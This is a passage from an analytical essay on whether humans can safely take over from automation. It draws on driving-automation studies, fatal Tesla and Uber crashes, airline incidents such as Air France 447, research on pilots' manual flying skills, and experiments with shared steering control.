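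The regulation addresses this by making the active system responsible for sudden danger, so a driver who was watching a film is not expected to resolve an emergency in two seconds. The system must manage all situations, including failures, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Level 3 still depends on the driver as a fallback for motorway exits, roadworks, bad weather and other limits that usually leave time for a handover.

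Too few Level 3 cars have been on the road for crash records to show whether they are safer than manual driving. Honda leased 100 in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, first for traffic up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h, and BMW followed in 2024. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models for particular roads. A month later Mercedes said it was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for now, and press reports blamed high costs and weak demand.

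In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles, which may not need a driver. It also amended about 90 existing regulations, some of which assumed that every vehicle has driver controls. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must keep monitoring it after sale. The international motoring federation FIA cautions, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, that the rules are the start of a framework and do not prove that the technology works.

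### When the car gives no warning

A car issues a takeover request when it detects that it has reached its limit. In a silent failure it detects no problem, so the driver has to judge when to take over. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, staged such failures in a simulator to study drivers' sense of responsibility under different ways of sharing or trading the steering. The automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered on a collision course without alerting the driver. The 24 drivers knew such failures could happen, whereas a driver on a real road may have watched the same system work perfectly for months.

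Drivers who are watching the road may still not act in time. In test-track experiments published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary dummy car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they had seen it. Reminders to keep their eyes on the road or hands on the wheel did not solve the problem. Many of those who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

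This matters for how good the automation has to be. Let e be the share of hazards that it mishandles without warning, q the chance that the supervising driver fails to rescue the situation, and h the chance that someone driving manually would crash when faced with a hazard. Supervised automation is safer than manual driving if

e × q < h

If q is 28%, the automation can mishandle at most 3.6 times as many hazards as a manual driver would. If drivers missed only 1% of the failures, it could mishandle 100 times as many. Victor's test was meant to surprise people, so 28% is probably too high for everyday driving. But drivers are also likely to miss a larger share of failures as the automation improves, because they relax when a system seldom fails. Better automation can therefore improve safety less than its makers expect.

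On real roads, drivers often step in without a signal. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 Level 2 takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206. In 66% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver had begun to do so before the automation disengaged.

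Danger often increased briefly after the handover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This is partly because even a prompt driver needs time to build up braking force, but it suggests that emergency braking should remain ready after a driver takes over. The recordings can't be used to estimate q, because a driver who never noticed a hazard would not have taken over.

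### The fatal crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated several fatal crashes in which a person was supposed to be supervising the automation. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway while Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, was steering and controlling the speed. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, during which the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation.

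In March 2018 a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the wedge of road before a motorway exit, sped up, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not brake or steer, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. A year later, a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, drove under a crossing lorry, in a crash much like the one in 2016.

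An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. The vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her movement each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. When the software detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

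The operator was supposed to cover this sort of gap, but she had been looking at her phone for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and did little to check that operators were watching. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software drove. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, and its system avoided hitting her in 17.

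NHTSA found many other crashes like these four. In April 2024 it closed an investigation that had reviewed 956 reported crashes of Teslas thought to be using Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The agency had enough detail in 109 cases to judge how long the danger was visible, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. These figures show that the drivers often had enough time to react, and that human reaction speed was not the main problem. They don't give a crash rate, because the agency had no matching count of hazards that drivers dealt with successfully.

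### Making the driver watch

Older systems check a driver's attention by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. A driver can produce these forces with one hand while reading a phone, and some people have hung weights on the wheel to get the same effect. Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. The United Nations rules for partial automation now require cars to check for visual attention and to warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, by which time a car at 120 km/h has travelled 167 metres.

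Drivers respond to monitoring. In one condition of Merat and colleagues' experiment, the automation switched off if the driver looked away for ten seconds, and about half the drivers had learned to keep it on by the third time. But switching off also returns control to drivers when they are least ready for it, and their eyes wandered more after these handovers than after handovers at fixed intervals.

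Drivers also learn how to keep attention warnings from escalating. IIHS followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month and set off 3,858 attention warnings. As the weeks passed, they got more first warnings but let fewer of them escalate. They had learned to respond in time to keep the system running, but not necessarily to watch the road. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 partial automation systems as poor.

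A good camera should lower q, but it can only detect where the driver's eyes are pointing. The drivers who crashed in Victor's experiment were looking at the obstacle. In 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver with a camera, hit stationary vehicles on American motorways at night, killing three people.

### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Two senior people at IIHS seemed to disagree in 2026 about whether partial automation makes driving safer. Jessica Jermakian, who runs its vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control combined with lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). She added that drivers using it were more likely to be distracted. David Harkey, the institute's president, also worried about distraction, but he told the Washington radio station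 WTOP (2026) that partial automation systems "can also have a positive safety benefit".

The two statements are compatible. Jermakian was describing what the institute had found in its data, and Harkey was describing what such systems might be able to do. A car that keeps a steady gap and stays in its lane should avoid some crashes, and any extra distraction should cause others. The net effect might be close to zero or too small to measure, and it might differ between systems with weak and strong monitoring. Neither cited new crash figures, so Jermakian's statement is the better summary of the evidence so far.

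In studies published in 2024, IIHS and its sister data institute compared Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes, which supports her view. Nissans with the system had fewer crashes of some kinds, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where people seldom use the system, so something else about those cars was probably responsible. The PARTS data also showed no extra benefit from lane centering.

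Tesla reports much better results, with several times as many miles per crash on Autopilot as without it. However, people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted an earlier set of Tesla's figures for this, an apparent 43% reduction in the crash rate shrank to 10%. After he also allowed for the age of Tesla's drivers, it became an increase of about 11%. The raw comparison is therefore very weak evidence that Autopilot is safer, though Goodall's result doesn't show that it is dangerous, because he had to estimate where and by whom it was used.

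A count of Autopilot deaths can't show that partial automation is unsafe, because people driving manually also look at their phones and hit stationary vehicles, and their crashes kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States. To judge partial automation, researchers need crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads with the system on and off. Carmakers have published very little of the data needed for this comparison.

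### Can people supply the answer?

Some evidence favours the human supervisor. In a 2014 review, de Winter and colleagues found that automation can make drivers more aware of their surroundings if they have a reason to pay attention, since they no longer spend effort on steering. Drivers became less aware when they turned to other tasks. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT followed 21 Teslas in everyday use and concluded in 2019 that the drivers had stayed fairly vigilant and dealt with difficult situations. But those cars covered only about 112,000 miles on Autopilot, and American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles. A study of that size can show that drivers usually cope, but it is far too small to detect rare fatal lapses.

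None of this evidence refutes the second premise, that people cope better with situations nobody planned for, because that premise is about what people can do when they are paying attention. An attentive driver would have easily recognised a crossing lorry or a woman pushing a bicycle, both of which the machines failed to handle. But a person who has been supervising a car, or ignoring it, cannot be assumed to be that attentive. The safety of switching therefore depends on the human's risk after the transfer, and the takeover experiments suggest that this can be much higher than the risk for someone who was driving all along.

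How much a driver can help depends mostly on the time available. If a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, the car can slow down or stop, so a driver who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene is still useful. If a lorry crosses a fast road, the driver has only a few seconds to use their better judgment. For situations like that, a designer has to either keep the driver involved beforehand or build a car that can reach a safe state without help.

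## Handing control back to pilots

Airline crews should be the people best able to rescue a situation that a machine was not built for. Airlines select their pilots, train them and keep testing them, and pilots at cruising height usually have more time to think than drivers do. Some crews have saved aircraft after failures that no checklist covered, but others have crashed aircraft that were still flyable when the autopilot disconnected.

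### Three rescues

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over flying from the first officer. He also started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before he would have reached that step in the checklist, which was meant for engine failures at much greater heights. About three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, he landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

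The crew's main contribution was deciding where to land. In later simulations, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but one who waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem, did not. US investigators concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival. The automation also helped a lot. The flight computers, including their stall protection, kept working normally because Sullenberger started the generator early.

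Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, was climbing out of Singapore on 4 November 2010 when a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. Fragments tore through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines, and dozens of fault messages appeared. The autopilot flew a holding pattern for most of an hour while the crew worked through the messages. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three because the captain was having a routine check. They didn't follow every instruction on the screen. For example, they decided against moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because the fuel system might be leaking. They also tested how the damaged aircraft handled before trying to land. A computer program calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. The captain landed by hand, and nobody was hurt.

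On 19 July 1989, the pilots of United Airlines Flight 232 were left with almost no useful automation. The fan disc of the DC-10's tail engine burst over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces. The manufacturer had thought losing all three too unlikely to need a procedure. With help from Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, the crew steered for about 40 minutes by varying the power of the two remaining engines. They reached the runway at Sioux City, but were flying too fast and descending too steeply when they hit it. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

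No machine of the time could have done what that crew did. But in 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, with a computer controlling the flight path through engine thrust alone. The system did not enter airline service, but it showed that engineers could automate this improvisation once they knew they needed it. Results varied widely for other crews who lost all their hydraulics. A Japan Airlines 747, which had also lost most of its tail fin, crashed in 1985, killing 520 people. In 2003 a missile hit a DHL cargo aircraft over Baghdad, and its three-man crew landed it safely using thrust.

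### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with small tubes, called Pitot probes, that face into the airflow. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the probes on Air France Flight 447 as it cruised over the Atlantic at night. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructs the next four minutes from the flight recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

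| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft rolls right. The copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and soon asks him several times to descend. |
| 31 s | The left display shows the correct speed again, but the aircraft has slowed by about 50 knots and is still climbing. |
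| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

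The copilot announced almost immediately that he had control, so this was a very fast takeover by the measure used in driving experiments. But his steering did more harm than the fault. When BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without his inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled but hardly changed its height. All three displayed speeds agreed again after about a minute. The crew never applied the emergency procedure, which keeps the aircraft safe without a speed reading by setting a known nose angle and engine power.

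The aircraft's displays made recovery harder. At extreme angles of attack, the computers rejected the sensor readings, so the stall warning stopped while the stall was at its worst. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, some readings became valid and the warning returned. The guidance bars that show pilots where to steer also reappeared several times, sometimes in a climb mode.

Airbus had a procedure for the unreliable speed readings that occurred on Air France 447, and all three pilots had practised for such readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. A machine can also hold a fixed nose angle and power. On the newer Airbus A350, computers can estimate airspeed from other measurements, so the autopilot does not have to disconnect whenever the speed probes fail. The accident is therefore better evidence of the danger of an unexpected transfer of control than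 of how people handle novel problems.

### How other crews handled the same fault

BEA also examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s from five airlines lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. None of the crews followed the full procedure or even its emergency steps, and four did not correctly identify the problem. Even so, every aircraft stayed within safe limits, and every crew eventually got the autopilot working again. Apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude.

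These crews mostly succeeded by holding the aircraft roughly steady until the readings came back. Another A330 crew, from the Brazilian airline TAM, came closer to disaster in 2003. Both pilots pulled the nose up, then reacted to stall warnings by pushing it down so hard that everyone on board briefly became weightless or was forced upward. BEA left this flight out of the 13 because there was no crew report.

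Adding Air France 447 to the 13 gives one crash in 14 cases, or about 7%. This isn't a reliable failure rate, because investigators always learn of a crash, while a crew whose speed readings return after half a minute might not file a detailed report. BEA knew of several more cases but had too little information to study them. If only one in ten successful recoveries leaves enough data to study, there were 130 recoveries rather than 13, and the failure rate is about 0.8%.

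Famous rescues have the opposite bias. People remember the Hudson landing because it was extraordinary, and a list of such landings leaves out crews who tried something similar and died. A rescue also doesn't show that the human was the safer controller in general, since the same pilots may make mistakes on other days that automation would have prevented.

### Looking for the recoveries nobody investigates

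The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, uses observations from normal flights as well as accident and incident reports. On the observed flights, trained observers sit in the cockpit and record problems and how the crew deals with them.

The observers recorded aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. The group also found malfunctions in 15% of the accidents it reviewed and in more than half of the major incidents, which it treats as cases where the pilots coped. Airlines were making more than 30 million flights a year at the time. If the observed flights were typical, crews faced malfunctions on at least six million flights a year, and almost all of those flights landed safely.

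This is weaker evidence for the human crew than it sounds, because most of these malfunctions were probably minor and backup equipment dealt with some of them. The 20% and the 15% also aren't comparable, because the observers counted any malfunction that posed a threat, whereas accident investigators counted only those that contributed to the accident. To test the second premise, researchers would need to count only serious failures without a suitable procedure, and nobody seems to have done this for successes as well as accidents.

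A safe landing doesn't always show good judgment. The observers also recorded unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is, say, too fast or too high as it nears the runway. Crews are normally supposed to break off such an approach and go around, but 97% continued and landed safely. About a tenth of those exceeded a limit, for example by touching down too far along the runway. Of the few crews who went around, 98% exceeded a limit while doing so. Pilots rarely fly this manoeuvre outside the simulator, and several instructors told the working group that it was demanding.

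The working group found very few sources that record what pilots do well, and worried that designers and regulators who studied only errors might remove something the system depends on. Observers reported that only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first programmed it. Pilots constantly adapt to changes in weather, traffic and clearances. This is good evidence that today's airliners need somebody to adapt the plan, but these routine changes are very different from an emergency such as a burst engine.

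### Whether flying skill fades

Bainbridge predicted that operators who mostly monitor a machine would lose the skill to take over from it. The working group found manual handling errors in more than 60% of the accident reports it reviewed. This fits her prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the figure doesn't show whether those pilots had ever flown better. The accident rate was at its lowest ever, so any loss of skill had not outweighed the benefits of automation and other improvements.

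*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, removing different parts of the automation to see which skills suffer. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which supplies steering guidance, off. Their hand-flying was still mostly sound, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and go-around without a significant error.

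The experimenters then made three instruments give false readings, after secretly switching off the system that normally announces such faults.

| Fault | Pilots who diagnosed it | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lags | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
| The pilot's heading indicator is wrong | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
| All the airspeed displays are wrong | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

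In the airspeed test, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as they should have, but only five added thrust. Half of them set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The test was harder than a real flight in one respect, because the experimenters had told the second pilot, a member of the research team, not to offer advice.

During other parts of the flight, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. The explanation is plausible, but the study was small and relied on volunteers. It also did not measure the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some may never have learned these skills well. Pilots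 who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the faults.

Other studies have found weaknesses in hand-flying itself. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline licence when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) gave pilots of highly automated aircraft a difficult approach to fly by hand, and measured their control movements and how closely they kept to the flight path. They found that flying in the previous few weeks mattered more than total career hours.

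Long-haul pilots should be especially vulnerable to losing manual flying skills, because they fly many hours but make few landings. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline chose nearly all of them at random, so the results don't depend on which pilots were confident enough to volunteer. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. In the simulator, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to follow a radio beam to the runway by hand. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed beyond the licensing limit.

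The captains were also 20 years older on average and had left flight school 20 years earlier. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly separates these explanations. It covers 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul predicted their performance better than anything else, which makes it less likely that age or rank explains the difference.

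But the two fleets fly different aircraft. In the earlier experiment, the captains flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Haslbeck and colleagues reply that the cockpits are very similar, that both aircraft respond to the stick at comparable rates, and that pilots of both must meet the same limits. They may be right that practice is the main cause. A cleaner test would follow the same pilots as they moved between fleets, or test both groups in the same simulator once they had become used to it.

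The Air France 447 copilots had the kind of recent flying experience identified as a risk in these studies. In the previous three months, the one who took control had flown 191 hours but made only seven landings. The other had flown the outward leg to Rio partly because he had not landed an A330 since early March and needed to keep his qualification current. But the plane crashed because of how the crew flew and understood it at high altitude, and more landings might not have helped.

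### What pilots have that drivers don't

A driver typically passes one test and may never take another. The pilots in Haslbeck and colleagues' first experiment had four simulator sessions a year, and the airline could check their performance each time. Pilots must also pass regular medical examinations and requalify for each type of aircraft, whereas a driver can buy a car with unfamiliar automation and drive it the same day.

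Airliners have two pilots at the controls for most of a flight, so one can fly while the other reads the checklist, talks to controllers and looks for mistakes. On Air France 447, the second copilot noticed the climb and got his colleague to lower the nose for a while. However, two pilots can share the same confusion. The second copilot later took control, but his colleague took it back almost immediately without announcing it, and near the end both were moving their sidesticks at once.

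Procedures also help, because crews don't have to invent a response under stress. But pilots must first recognise which procedure applies, and the Air France crew never did. The Hudson crew did, but ran out of time to finish the procedure.

Time is probably the biggest difference between pilots and drivers. The Qantas crew could spend nearly an hour on fault messages because the aircraft was stable and had empty sky around it. Even Sullenberger had minutes, while a driver who looks up to find a lorry across the road has a few seconds. An aircraft at cruising height can also drift off its path for a while without hitting anything, as happened to the 13 crews that BEA studied. A car that drifts two metres sideways may already be in someone else's lane.

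A rescue by an airline crew is weak evidence that an ordinary driver could take over in an emergency. Air France 447 is more relevant to cars, because it shows that even trained pilots can fail to take over well when they have a second person to help and enough altitude to give them several minutes.

### Flying with fewer pilots

If human crews contribute a lot to safety, removing one pilot should make flying measurably more dangerous unless new technology compensates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two proposals. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft would need only one pilot for the whole flight.

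The researchers, from the Dutch aerospace institute NLR, could not show that flying with one pilot, or leaving one pilot alone in the cruise, would be as safe as flying with today's crew. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes their finding that equivalent safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes a similar finding for the cruise. EASA published the findings in June 2025 and paused its work on the idea. By September, AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) described regulatory progress as effectively halted.

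The finding is that evidence of equal safety between the two arrangements is missing, and it applies to cockpits that manufacturers designed for two people. It doesn't prove that one arrangement is more dangerous or measure how much safety the second pilot adds. Regulators are still right to put the burden of proof on the change, since airlines already fly very safely with two pilots.

The reasons behind it also matter for the second premise. AFM lists the main unsolved risks as pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness, and the loss of cross-checking. The first three are weaknesses of the remaining pilot that a second pilot makes up for, so they don't show that people are better than machines at handling surprises. Cross-checking comes closer to showing this, because a second pilot may catch an unexpected problem that the automation misses, but much of cross-checking is catching the other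 pilot's mistakes.

The study is therefore better evidence about the value of two pilots over one than about the value of a pilot over a machine. Comparing a pilot with a machine would require an airliner that could complete a flight on its own after serious failures, and emergency landing systems for small aircraft are still far from that. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA will reconsider leaving one pilot alone in the cruise only after developers have built and rigorously tested "smart cockpit" systems. These would have to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an autonomous safety backup. If that backup could replace the resting pilot in an emergency, airlines would have reason to ask how much they still needed the pilot at the controls.

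## Steering together through the same wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and the machine steer at the same time by applying forces to the same wheel. The driver never lets go, so they don't have to answer a takeover request or find a button to regain control. If they disagree with the machine's steering, they can push against it. But the two can also pull in opposite directions, and the car may then take a course that neither was steering toward.

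### How forces divide the steering

The machine first calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on its planned path. A motor then turns the wheel towards that angle, pulling harder the further away the wheel is. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, an early simulator study from the University of Michigan, used the simplest rule:

torque = K × (machine's target angle − actual angle of the wheel)

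Torque is turning force, and K, the gain, sets how stiff the motor feels. The motor acts like a spring between the wheel and the target angle. A driver who agrees with the motor's steering can relax and let the wheel turn, while one who disagrees stiffens their arms and overrides it. Either way, the driver's hands feel which way the motor is pulling and how hard.

If the driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, with stiffness H, the wheel settles where the two springs balance. Leaving out the force with which the tyres centre the wheel, that is at

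actual angle = (H × driver's target + K × machine's target) ÷ (H + K)

Realistic values of K come from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which compared a soft setting of about 6 newton metres per radian with a stiff one of about 18 (a radian is about 57 degrees). Suppose the machine's target is 30 degrees to the left, the driver wants to go straight, and the driver's arms have a stiffness of 6. The wheel settles at 15 degrees with the soft motor and 22.5 degrees with the stiff one. If the driver tenses up to a stiffness of 18, these angles fall to 7.5 and 15 degrees.

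Holding the wheel straight against that 30-degree target takes about 3 newton metres with the soft motor and nearly 10 with the stiff one. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, this is like holding up 1.7 kilograms at the rim with the soft motor and 5 kilograms with the stiff one. A startled driver could easily resist the soft motor, but might not manage to resist the stiff one in time.

The same Michigan group used a slightly more complicated law in an experiment on who should have control. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, calculated the motor command as

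τ(t) = kp × [θA(t) − θ(t)] + ki × ∫ [θA(t) − θ(t)] dt

Here θA is the machine's target angle and θ is the actual angle. The first term is the spring again. The second adds up the difference between the angles over time, so the motor pulls harder the longer the wheel stays away from the target. Raising kp makes the wheel follow the target more closely but also makes it harder to override. Raising ki removes small errors that would otherwise persist, but it also makes the force against a resisting driver build faster. With the experiment's gains (kp = 40 and ki = 80), a constant difference doubles the motor command in half a second and triples it in one second.

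Two features kept the program's steering from turning into a struggle with the driver. The program planned a new path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the wheel's current angle, so its target tended to move towards the driver's course. It also reset the sum to zero once the wheel had matched the target for five readings in a row.

### Blending two commands in software

Engineers can also combine the two commands in a computer, without connecting them through forces:

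u = a × u_human + (1 − a) × u_machine

The car carries out u, and a is the driver's share of the control, between 0 and 1. The equation for the two springs has the same form, with a equal to H ÷ (H + K). On a shared wheel, drivers change their share by tensing or relaxing, and they feel the motor's pull before the car has moved far. In software, a program sets that share, and drivers may not learn of the machine's command until the car does something they did not ask for.

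Averaging is dangerous when there are two separate safe paths. Suppose a pedestrian steps out ahead, with room to pass on either side, and the driver steers 20 degrees to the left while the machine steers 20 degrees to the right. Either command alone would avoid the pedestrian, but with a at 0.5, their average sends the vehicle straight at the pedestrian. The same thing can happen on a shared wheel when the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, but there the driver can feel the opposition and, if there is time, give way or push harder.

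A fixed share of control causes trouble even when the two commands don't point in opposite directions. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues had 32 drivers test software blending in a simulator. After a takeover request, the car gave equal weight to the driver's commands and to those of a model based on an experienced driver's recorded driving. The vehicle ahead braked hard, either at the moment of the request or one second later.

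On average, blending left a larger minimum time to collision than an immediate return to manual control. In the more urgent case, 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds. But drivers generally braked later with blending, and several crashed in the urgent case. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to mental overload. Weakened braking may also have contributed. If the machine commands no braking, a driver who presses the pedal fully gets only half the braking, which doubles the stopping distance. With a shared pedal or wheel, the driver could have pushed harder.

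### Obstacles that only one of them could see

*Who's the Boss?* tested whether driver and machine could each compensate when the other couldn't detect an obstacle. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles in each run. The experimenters hid two from the driver by leaving them off the screen, and another two from the machine by withholding their positions. Both could detect the other six. Obstacles came into range 40 metres ahead, about four seconds away.

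The participants drove three runs under each of three arrangements. With shared torque, the driver and the motor both steered throughout. With the autopilot, the machine steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over. In the third arrangement, the driver steered until the machine predicted a collision and took over with a stiffer motor. The participants and the machine also each drove alone.

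| Who could detect the obstacle | Shared torque | Button-operated autopilot | Machine-initiated takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 hit | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Only the machine | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Only the driver | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| All obstacles | 6 of 330 (1.8%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

Drivers alone and the machine alone each hit 20% of the obstacles, because the experiment was designed so that each could not detect that share, and each hit only those. Steering together still cut collisions to between 1.8% and 6.7%, because the partner that could detect an obstacle helped avoid it.

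The ranking of the three arrangements is much less certain, because the overall differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.398). The arrangement made a significant difference only for obstacles hidden from the driver, where machine-initiated takeover did far worse than the other two. When the wheel suddenly turned for no visible reason, drivers were often unwilling to let go and kept the vehicle heading toward the obstacle. With the autopilot, the machine was already steering, so drivers mostly let it continue. Automatic emergency braking largely avoids this problem, because a driver's grip on the wheel doesn't stop the brakes from working.

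The teams also hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both partners could detect. When driving alone, the drivers and the machine hit none of the 288 obstacles they could detect. They would have hit about four at the teams' rate, so working together probably caused some collisions.

These added collisions matter more when blind spots are rare. With shared torque, the team hit about 0.5% of the obstacles that both could detect. If drivers and machines each missed only about one obstacle in 200, instead of one in five, that collision rate would cancel the team's benefit over a driver alone. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single collision, but the experiment's high fault rate clearly favours teams over individuals.

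The experimenters never hid an obstacle from both partners. On a real road, fog, glare or darkness can blind a camera and a person together. Even if each missed 20% of obstacles independently, both would miss the same 4%, more than twice the total rate at which the shared-torque teams hit obstacles. The participants also knew that each run would contain two obstacles they could not see and two that the machine could not detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who have used a reliable system for months would be less prepared.

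### Better lane keeping and faster driving

Shared torque most reliably helps drivers keep to the middle of the lane. In Griffiths and Gillespie's first experiment, 11 people followed a road on a screen that stayed blank except when they pressed a key for a one-second glimpse. With the motor helping, they strayed about a third less from the centre line and asked for 29% fewer glimpses. But there were obstacles in the middle of the road, and the machine had no information about them. The share of obstacles that drivers hit rose from 1.7% to 6.0%, because the motor kept pulling them back towards the centre. The share also rose, from 0.6% to 2.8%, when drivers could see the road all the time.

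A motor that steers away from the obstacle can help drivers avoid it. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a 2011 study by Mulder and Abbink, in which drivers with haptic shared control hit 15.2% of obstacles that were 1.4 seconds away, compared with 21.2% for drivers steering manually. In both studies, the result depended on whether the machine's target path was safe.

The effect of shared control on lane keeping can be too small to matter. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a written version of a debate, contains much of the evidence. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres from it with shared torque, a 1.3-centimetre improvement that makes the car hardly any safer. On a wider road in another study, the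 distance fell from 23 centimetres to between 14 and 16.

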